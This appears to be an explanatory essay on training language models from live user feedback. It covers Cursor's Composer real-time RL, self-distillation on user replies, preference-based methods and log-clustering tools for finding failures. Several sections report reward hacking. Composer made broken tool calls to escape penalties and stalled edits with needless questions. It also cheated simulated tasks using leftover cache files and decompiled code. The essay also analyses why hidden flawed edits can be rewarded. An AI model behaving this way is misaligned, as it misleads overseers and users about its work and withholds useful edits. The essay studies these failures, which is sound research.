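Composer, Cursor's second model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to carry out a request. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, where the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company adds training on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs a set of tests to catch any serious decline. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

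Cursor has not published the reward. In Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model, declined to discuss the reward signal and said only that live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, gives some idea of the reward by explaining how Cursor judges the agent in experiments. One measure is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a set time. For another, a language model reads the user's reply. Asking for the next feature suggests satisfaction, and pasting in an error message suggests the opposite. This language model is a kind of learned judge, but it interprets something the user has done, whereas Meta's classifier predicts a reaction that hasn't happened.

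In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and training can compare the attempts, but in live training a real user sees only one. If the user is unhappy, the task may have been hard, the request unclear or the attempt poor, and a single reaction doesn't show which. Only very large batches average out this noise. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people won't keep using a bad one and supplying feedback. Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top".

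The measured gains were small. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's code stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3 per cent faster. The announcement gives no starting rates or margins of error. The first two gains are also unsurprising if the reward used the same signals. Still, small gains could add up if a company can make them several times a day.

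### Two ways around a penalty

Composer learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. The first involved tool calls, such as a command to read a file, which must follow the correct format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a penalty.

A model can learn to make broken calls even when the company discards the examples that contain them. Suppose success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of −1. An honest attempt at a task with a 20 per cent chance of success then has an average reward of −0.6, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Other responses must become more likely in their place, and the broken call was the only response that training never made less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as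 failures.

The second gap was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so a response that changed no code could not lose reward on that part. The model started to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask some questions, because asking about an ambiguous request is better than rewriting the wrong file. But the rate of edits fell steeply and would have kept falling. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and adjusted the reward until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

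### Why chat models asked fewer questions and Composer asked more

One company's reward encouraged the model to ask clarifying questions, and the other's discouraged it. To see how a chat product's reward can discourage questions, suppose a request is ambiguous and the model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing what the user meant. If a right guess gets a heart 1 time in 100, and a wrong guess or a question never gets one, then guessing earns 0.002 hearts on average and asking earns 0. Guessing earns more however unlikely it is to be right, because a wrong guess earns no less than a question.

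Under Tab's example reward, guessing at an edit with a 20% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05. Asking scores 0, as it does in chat, but here it is the better choice because a failed edit scores below zero, while a failed chat answer does not.

This simple account predicts that Composer would ask about risky edits and keep making safe ones, but the fall in edits seemed likely to continue. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a "particular quirk" in the reward function, which meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, but they don't say what the quirk was.

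Both rewards also give a question no credit for the better answer it makes possible. If asking raises the chance of success from 20 to 90 per cent, the expected reward rises from 0.002 to 0.009 for the next chat answer and from −0.05 to 0.65 for the next edit. A reward for the whole exchange would favour asking in both products. If the request had been clear and the edit already had a 90 per cent chance of success, a question would gain nothing, and a small penalty for taking the user's time would make it better to edit at once. A company wants roughly this balance, but the penalty is hard to set because a question that one user can answer in two seconds may require another to look something up.

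The evidence for the comparison is uneven. Han and colleagues measured a drop of about half, but they counted any question at the end of a response, including stock offers such as "How can I help you further?", so some of the drop may be harmless. One of their examples is more worrying. A user says they are unhappy, and the higher-scoring response replaces the closing "What's on your mind?" with reassurance and a list of resources. Nie and colleagues found the preference for long answers over clarifying questions in their scoring model, but did not report it in a model that users talked to. Cursor saw the effect in live use, but published a chart of edit rates rather than a count of questions.

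### Whether live users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a gap. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. Cheating in a simulation just raises the model's score, whereas real users want to get something done and will be annoyed if the model cheats, so each hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. That is correct but doesn't help much, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

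Their own two examples only partly fit the argument. Programmers who used Composer presumably did run into broken tool calls and needless questions. Any annoyance they felt didn't correct the model, because Cursor was discarding the broken calls and the reward didn't penalise the questions. Staff caught the problem with the questions by watching the edit rate. Monitoring also works without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it found a leftover cache file and worked out the format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it needed. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor find and diagnose these cheats.

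Meta's experience is a more serious problem for the argument, because it shows that live users can't expose a hack they enjoy. The version that said "bye" too much received 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline, even though users were free to react badly. Hearts were the only measure of users' happiness that training used.

Nor can they expose one that they don't notice, and here code is a harder test than chat. Suppose the model can write an edit that looks finished but has a hidden flaw, and that users notice the flaw and reject the edit with probability *n*. With Tab's example reward, the flawed edit earns

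$$0.75\,(1-n) - 0.25\,n = 0.75 - n$$

Admitting that it can't do the task would get the model a reward of 0. The flawed edit therefore has the higher expected reward unless users catch more than three quarters of such flaws before the company calculates the reward. Composer's actual reward is surely different, but any reward for accepted or surviving code will have some threshold like this. A larger penalty for rejected edits would lower the threshold, but would also make the model more reluctant to edit at all.

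Programmers probably don't catch that many. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96 per cent of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it to the project's history. Cursor's users are also checking code less often, or at least less formally. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that cites Cursor's usage report, the share of changes by Cursor's agent that were committed without a separate manual acceptance step rose from 7 per cent on 1 January 2026 to 36.3 per cent by 16 May. Some of those changes may have been reviewed later. But Cursor also reports that the median set of changes submitted for review has more than doubled in size since January, so reviewers have more to read each time.

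Users may keep an agent's code because they haven't examined it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of programmers' sessions with coding agents, found that 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. The share was 65.0 per cent in "vibe coding" sessions, where the user leaves the writing to the agent. The paper notes that the agents' code could have suited those users better, or those users could have examined it less. A company that rewards its model when users keep its code can't tell which happened either, so it would reward unexamined code as well as code that suited the user.

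Survival also depends on how the company measures it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7 per cent of the commits that later modified agents' code. The agent that had written the code made most of the rest. Devin, an autonomous coding agent, made these self-corrections soon after its code was merged, so they count for more when survival is measured over a short window. A reward based on such a window could penalise an agent for fixing its own mistakes.

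The speed of the cycle makes these problems worse. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A user can find out in an hour that a program doesn't start, but a security hole or a calculation that goes wrong on 29 February may take months to appear. By then the company has released hundreds of newer versions. Their argument is therefore strongest for hacks that immediately hinder the user, provided that the reward reflects the user's irritation.

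They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano says the cycle will have to lengthen for the same reason. But a verdict on hours of work doesn't show which step went wrong. In simulated training for Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with this by adding a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and training the model to act as it would have with the hint. It is unclear whether the company still trains on live use. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, its August 2026 announcement of a model built with SpaceXAI, describes model-generated examples and a wide range of simulated tasks, but doesn't mention rewards from users.

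## Training on what users write next

A heart or a rejected edit gives the company one number for a whole answer, while a typed reply can show which part was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer yes or no. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

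The typed reply makes the user's reason unambiguous, which a thumbs-down would not. Training on a thumbs-down also makes the whole answer less likely, including the "YES", which the user didn't object to.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much the extra detail helps. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, many of them about code, maths or logic, and had a language model plant errors in them, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. Other models then tried to repair the answers with varying amounts of help from a simulated user. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repaired 49 per cent with no feedback, 60 per cent when the user said only that the answer was wrong (roughly what a thumbs-down conveys), 66 per cent when the user named the problem, and 81 per cent when the user also gave the correction.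 Detail helped the larger Gemini 3 Flash less, because it could find more of the mistakes itself. It repaired 86 per cent with no feedback, and 90, 93 and 96 per cent with the same three levels of feedback.

### Finding feedback in the logs

Only some replies comment on the previous answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5 per cent of them as retries of an earlier request with feedback added. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

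Liu et al. and Don-Yehiya et al. sort feedback into the same five kinds: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it ("No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday"), pointing out a mistake without correcting it ("That is incorrect"), and asking for clarification ("Are you sure?"). They give a language model the whole conversation and definitions of the five kinds, and it labels the messages that fit.

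The labels contain many errors. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback that people had marked in full conversations, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models probably do better. Missing feedback only wastes data, but wrongly flagging a message can do harm, because training then treats a good answer as a failure when the user had just moved on to the next request.

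### Using the model as its own teacher

Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the classification. A model can often correct its answer when given a user's complaint, so they train it to give the corrected answer without the complaint. They call the method self-distillation. In distillation, one model learns to match another's probabilities. Here, the model learns to match the probabilities it produces when the user's reply is included in its input.

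The method starts with a logged conversation *x*, the answer *y* and the user's next message *o*. The model computes the probability of each token in the answer, including punctuation marks. The company then adds the user's message to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer. The model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again, without writing a new answer. The training signal for token number *i* is the change in its log-probability:

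$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the policy and *y* with the subscript "<*i*" stands for the tokens before number *i*. The value is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. With invented probabilities, the calculation for the water example looks like this:

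| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 70% | 75% | +0.07 |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
| is | 98% | 97% | −0.01 |
| wet | 95% | 94% | −0.01 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. After "YES, water", the next words are highly predictable, so the complaint hardly changes their probability.

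Training then uses the same kind of policy gradient as Cursor Tab, except that each token has its own value instead of sharing one reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

The comma becomes less likely after "YES", so the answer is more likely to end there. The update applies to the prompt without the complaint, so the next person who asks for a yes or no should get one on the first try.

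If the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the values stay close to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the model drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 × 4, so training would leave the model almost unchanged. The method therefore does not, in principle, need a classifier.

The note in the prompt is important because it tells the model to treat the user's message as guidance, rather than as evidence of what the model wrote. A complaint about format is most likely to follow an answer that broke the format, so a model that treated the complaint purely as evidence would make "YES, water is wet" more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a proof that the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden satisfaction, but the proof assumes that the model does treat the message as evidence, following Bayes' rule. They call their assumptions idealised, and the water example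 suggests that this one is unrealistic.

The method also depends on how the model reacts to users who are wrong. Suppose the model correctly answers "four" to the leap-year question and the user insists on "three". If the model tends to defer to users, the reply lowers the probability of "four", and training makes the correct answer less likely for all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the note for interpreting what users say.

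### Results from 14,000 conversations

The main experiment used 14,000 WildChat conversations from a set that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. In these conversations, users replied to about 50,000 of the model's answers. Each cell in the table below gives a model's score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
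|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (after fine-tuning) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (after preference training) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to a set of reference answers, with a correction for length. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. Arena-Hard, which also relies on an LLM judge, provides the hard prompts, mostly maths and coding, and the creative prompts. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

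The 4B model gained most on AlpacaEval, but its score on the hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret the user's reply less reliably. Chance may also have played a part, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The gains were small on IFEval, which is useful because its scores don't depend on a judge's taste. An increase of 1.3 points is about 7 of the test's 541 prompts.

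The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy. Copying those answers doesn't explain the gains, because ordinary fine-tuning on them cut the 4B model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The gains did depend on selecting conversations. With a random WildChat sample of the same size, the 8B model's AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

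Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, got a worse result when they tried self-distillation on 15,000 other examples of real feedback. Qwen3-8B fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval and from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval, and a 14B model from another family also declined on both tests. The team was testing self-distillation as a rival to its own method, used different data, and trained only a small set of added weights, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the result makes the original gains look fragile. The two papers also report different AlpacaEval scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 49.3 in one and 44.5 in the other, a gap larger than the improvement either team reports for the model.

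### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether using the content of a user's complaint helps more than knowing only that the user complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote replacements for answers that had drawn complaints, working either from the original request alone or from the request, the failed answer and the complaint together. They then fine-tuned two 7B models on 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other, using conversations from WildChat or from LMSYS, a public collection in which people were mostly trying out models.

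On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the replacements that used the complaint did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, they did worse in all four. A Mistral model trained on WildChat had the largest loss, scoring 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request closely.

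Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that complaints are useful, but that the usual way of measuring improvement fails to show this. They took 1,000 real complaints and had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revise each answer with and without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the complaint, then judged whether each revision had addressed it. Including the complaint raised the share of successful revisions from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

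The same judge gave a different verdict when it saw only the request and the two revisions and had to pick the better one. For Gemini, it chose the revision made without feedback 55 per cent of the time and the one made with feedback 33 per cent. Even in cases where only the revision made with feedback had dealt with the complaint, the judge chose it just 34 per cent of the time for Gemini and 54 per cent for Qwen.

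The planted errors help explain this. When two answers differed only in the planted error, the judge picked the one without it at least 96 per cent of the time. When it compared a repaired answer with an unrepaired one that Gemini had otherwise rewritten, it picked the repaired one only 55 per cent of the time. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often and content less often, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished style. It also tended to miss the errors that the revising model couldn't find by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on Qwen's revisions, picking the repaired answer 81 per cent of the time, but Qwen picked it only 68 per cent of the time when judging its own revisions.

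The evidence from planted errors is stronger than that from real complaints. Human annotators agreed well with the judge about whether a revision had fixed a planted error, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but kappa was only 0.24 for real complaints. Some answers counted as repaired may therefore still have been faulty, and the judge may have been right in some cases where it appeared wrong. The rise from 70 to 89 per cent also measures whether the model did what the user asked, which does not always improve the answer.

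The reply also doesn't settle whether training on complaints works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they tested only revision. A model revising an answer can read the complaint, whereas a trained model has to answer a new request without one. Judge bias also doesn't easily explain the losses that Liu and colleagues found. GPT-4 judged both of their benchmarks with the same instructions, but it mostly favoured the complaint-trained models on one and marked them down on the other. The bias could be stronger for long, difficult requests, but nobody has shown this.

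### What other methods take from the message

Wang and colleagues, whose method is called DRIFT, and Jin and colleagues both train on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model for the training step itself. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

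The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

DRIFT uses the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected answer. The preferred answer is a new attempt by the current model, which sees the complaint and an instruction to improve. Nobody checks that it is better. After two rounds of training on more than 10,000 complaints, a 7B model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent, but only from 39.7 to 42.7 per cent after correcting for length, so longer answers account for much of this gain.

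The wording of the complaints seems to have contributed little to DRIFT's gains. Wang and colleagues got nearly as good results when they left the complaint out of the prompt for the fresh attempt. Training on an artificial dataset that used GPT-4's scores instead of users' complaints raised the WildBench score to 50.9 after one round. DRIFT may therefore work mainly because it contrasts a weak answer from another model with a fresh one.

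Jin and colleagues make more use of the content of users' follow-up messages. Their model rewrites the failed answer to address the complaint, and DPO treats the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. The prompt also includes a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. In held-out conversations, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5 to 52.0 per cent, as judged by an LLM. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one about 73 per cent of the time.

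The complaints account for only part of that gain. When the model rewrote the answers without seeing the complaints, training still raised the win rate to 46.3 per cent. The team also used a reward model to discard poor rewrites, and without this filter the improvement shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. The complaints in the training data were also written about different answers, because the team had replaced ChatGPT's logged answers with Llama's.

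In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, without correcting it. Training on solutions rewritten with these hints raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, and the gains extended to science questions. But the simulated users knew where the errors were because human annotators had marked them. The published results also don't include a model that rewrote the solutions without the hints, so they don't show how much the hints contributed.

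Li and colleagues divide each message into separate points. The model classes a point as a fix if a fully correct answer to the original request would have to include it, and as an optional refinement if such an answer could leave it out. A factual correction would be a fix, and a request for an analogy from the kitchen would be a refinement. The method ignores points that give no usable direction, such as a new request.

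Selective self-learning uses fixes to change the model's default answers by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. A second set of added weights learns when a refinement would suit the request. Given the default answer, these weights either leave it unchanged or generate a short instruction for one revision. Qwen3-8B rose from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. The check adds computation to every answer, although it led to a revision in fewer than 20 per cent of cases on every test.

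All of these papers report AlpacaEval 2.0 scores with the correction for length:

| Method | What it takes from the message | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Result of a comparison test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The change in each token's probability | 49.3 → 51.9 (Qwen3-8B) | A fall from 44.5 to 41.8 when Li and colleagues tried it |
| DRIFT (Wang and colleagues) | Mainly that the answer failed | 39.7 → 42.7 (Qwen2.5-7B) | Nearly as good overall without the complaint's text |
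| Learning from human interaction (Jin and colleagues) | Instructions for a rewrite | 20.9 → 35.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 34.7 with rewrites that ignored the complaint |
| Selective self-learning (Li and colleagues) | Separate fixes and refinements | 44.5 → 47.7 (Qwen3-8B) | 44.6 when refinements also changed the default answers |

The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and data differ and Llama started with the most room to improve. An LLM judge gave every score, so the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe could affect every row.

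### Corrections for everyone and preferences for one user

Some replies are complaints that any user could fairly make after giving the same instruction, such as "I said YES or NO only". Other replies reflect only what one person wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model trained on that reply might start giving vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

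They therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each complaint by whether acting on it would improve the answer for another user with the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials counted, while requests for a shorter answer or a different tone did not. By this test, 47.9 per cent of the complaints applied generally, so about half are unsuitable for changing a model that everyone shares. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the classifications and marked 86 per cent of them as correct.

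Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a point as a fix only if every correct answer needs it. In the real conversations they studied, 19 per cent of the points were fixes, 43 per cent were refinements and 38 per cent were neither. The last group includes new requests, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already removed. Without that group, fixes make up 31 per cent of the points.

Plain self-distillation doesn't make this distinction. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of an email. The method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick", so the model will write more formally when people need help with work emails. That may suit this user, but in a shared model it changes the default for everyone. If as many users ask for casual rewrites, the effects may roughly cancel out, but otherwise the model drifts towards the more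 common preference. According to Jin and colleagues, 50 per cent of a sample of WildChat users preferred full answers and 36 per cent preferred concise ones, so a default that suits the larger group would still disappoint many people.

The evidence that separating preferences (refinements) from corrections improves the model is mixed. Li and colleagues' Qwen3-8B scored 47.0 on AlpacaEval when trained on corrections alone, but 44.6 when refinements could also change its default answers, which erased almost all of the gain. For their 14B model, Ministral 3, adding refinements raised the score slightly, from 64.3 to 64.6.

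A company can still use personal feedback for the person who gave it. Jin and colleagues gave their trained model a summary of the user's tastes before it answered. The judge then preferred its answers for personal fit 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 54.6, though its score for following instructions fell from 45.5 to 44.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues changed the model's weights instead. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original more than 85 per cent of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match.

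Real users would probably take much longer to teach a model their tastes. The simulated user was told to comment on every answer and to mention only the preference. Li and colleagues found that 97 per cent of simulated first replies were relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 50 per cent of real ones. Separate weights for each user would also be harder to store and run than a written summary, which the user could read and correct.

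## Finding frequent failures and repairing them

A single complaint, such as "I said YES or NO only", doesn't show whether the mistake happens once a week or thousands of times a day. Before retraining a model, a company has to find out how often each mistake occurs and which mistakes matter most. Accounts from Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI together describe ten steps for finding and repairing frequent failures.

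| Step | What software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the logs | Draws conversations at random or by quota | Which products, dates and languages to include |
| Remove private data | Finds and deletes identifying details | What counts as identifying, and who may see the raw text |
| Group similar conversations | Summarises each conversation and sorts the summaries | Which question each summary should answer |
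| Name the failure | Suggests a label for each group | Whether the group shows one failure, several or none |
| Count it | Classifies a random sample of conversations | The exact definition |
| Rank it | Multiplies frequency by severity | How severe each failure is |
| Write a test | Generates variations on real cases | What a correct answer looks like |
| Build training examples | Writes and filters candidate answers | Corrections in difficult cases |
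| Retrain | Runs the training | Which kind of repair to use |
| Check for regressions | Runs the old tests on the new version | Whether a loss elsewhere is acceptable |

### Grouping conversations that nobody reads

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for the early steps. A language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a set number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Finally, a language model reads samples from each cluster, writes a title and summary for it, and arranges the clusters in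 a hierarchy for analysts to browse. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For ordinary research, analysts see only these summaries and counts. Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and has a model check the remaining summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. This minimum also hides rare failures. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 2,000 would appear about 50 times and might barely form a cluster. One that occurs once in 200,000 would probably not appear at all.

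On 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio identified the correct broad topic 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. But a cluster of conversations on one topic, such as date arithmetic, will contain both right and wrong answers. To find failures, an analyst has to ask about the model's behaviour, and the published accuracy figures don't cover such questions.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question. Errors caused by the wording are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations.

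Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes several problems with using Claude to find failures by clustering conversations. If Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even when there isn't one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Labels also tend to be too negative, and a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a cluster about overconfidence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so the size of a cluster is a poor measure of how common a failure is. Anthropic recommends using open-ended clusters to learn what happens, and a separate classification into fixed categories to count how often.

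Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to find faults in Anthropic's safety filters without waiting for complaints. For each cluster, they compared how often the filters flagged conversations with how concerning Claude rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but examining the disagreements uncovered filter errors. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A company could compare any two automated checks in this way, although it would miss errors that both checks make.

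### Tracing a failure to its cause

A label such as "wrong answer" doesn't show what to repair. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA assistant that answers employees' questions about the company. One model sends each question to one of seven specialised sources, and a later stage rephrases the question for a document search. Employees gave 495 thumbs-down in three months, and the team traced 26 of these (5.25 per cent) to the wrong choice of source. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the holiday calendar instead of the company's policies. After reading 250 complaints more closely, the team attributed another 3.2 per cent to rephrasing. In one case, the system expanded the abbreviation for the real estate department into "Resource Planning".

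The team fine-tuned one model for choosing sources and another for rephrasing. The new model for choosing sources had a tenth as many parameters as the old one, responded 70 per cent faster and was 96 per cent accurate. Rephrasing accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent. The abstract calls failures in these two jobs the "two major failure modes", but together they account for only about one complaint in twelve. They were probably among the easiest causes to isolate and fix.

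The rephrasing test is also weak. The 3.2 per cent is eight complaints out of 250. The team generated 5,000 artificial examples from the faulty queries it had analysed, used 80 per cent for training, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Because the test examples came from the same few mistakes as the training examples, they don't show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar abbreviation. Complaints that arrived after the training data was complete would make a better test.

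The cause of a failure is harder to find when an agent acts over many steps. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates apps by tapping the screen. One wrong tap takes the model to the wrong page, and most of its later errors follow from that. An annotator therefore replays the failed attempt, marks the first key error, and supplies the correct action and a short reason. Counting every wrong step would make the later errors look like the main problem.

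### Ranking by frequency and by severity

Suppose a chat product has a million conversations a day and users rate 1 per cent of them. The table compares three invented failures, assuming that users also rate 1 per cent of the conversations containing each failure. The severity weights show how much worse one case of each failure is than an irritating stock phrase.

| Failure | How often | Cases a day | Ratings from those cases | Severity weight | Cases × weight |
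|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock phrase | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 200 a day | 1 | 20,000 |
| A wrong count of days | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 5 a day | 20 | 10,000 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 1 every 20 days | 10,000 | 50,000 |

A team that ranks failures by ratings will work on the stock phrase and may never learn about the encouragement of self-harm. Weighting failures by severity moves self-harm to the top only if one such case counts for more than 4,000 uses of the stock phrase. People have to judge what the weights should be, because they can't get them from logs.

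The team can't use ratings to confirm a repair of the rarest failure either. If a repair halves the number of stock phrases, related ratings fall from 200 a day to 100, which the team will notice at once. But if a repair halves the self-harm cases, the team can expect about five ratings in 200 days instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The company could instead run a classifier over every conversation. Suppose it catches four of the five self-harm cases each day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations. Staff would then read about 1,000 false alarms for every four real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

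Assuming an equal rating rate also overstates how well ratings reveal failures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. Ranking failures by complaints would therefore place this one even lower than its frequency suggests.

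In 2025, OpenAI chose which failures to repair by their severity. It defined the harmful patterns, estimated how often they occurred, had clinicians review the definitions, changed the model and the product, and measured again. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, which would make these groups about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

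More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses or rated them. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common in live traffic. But the clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the improvement.

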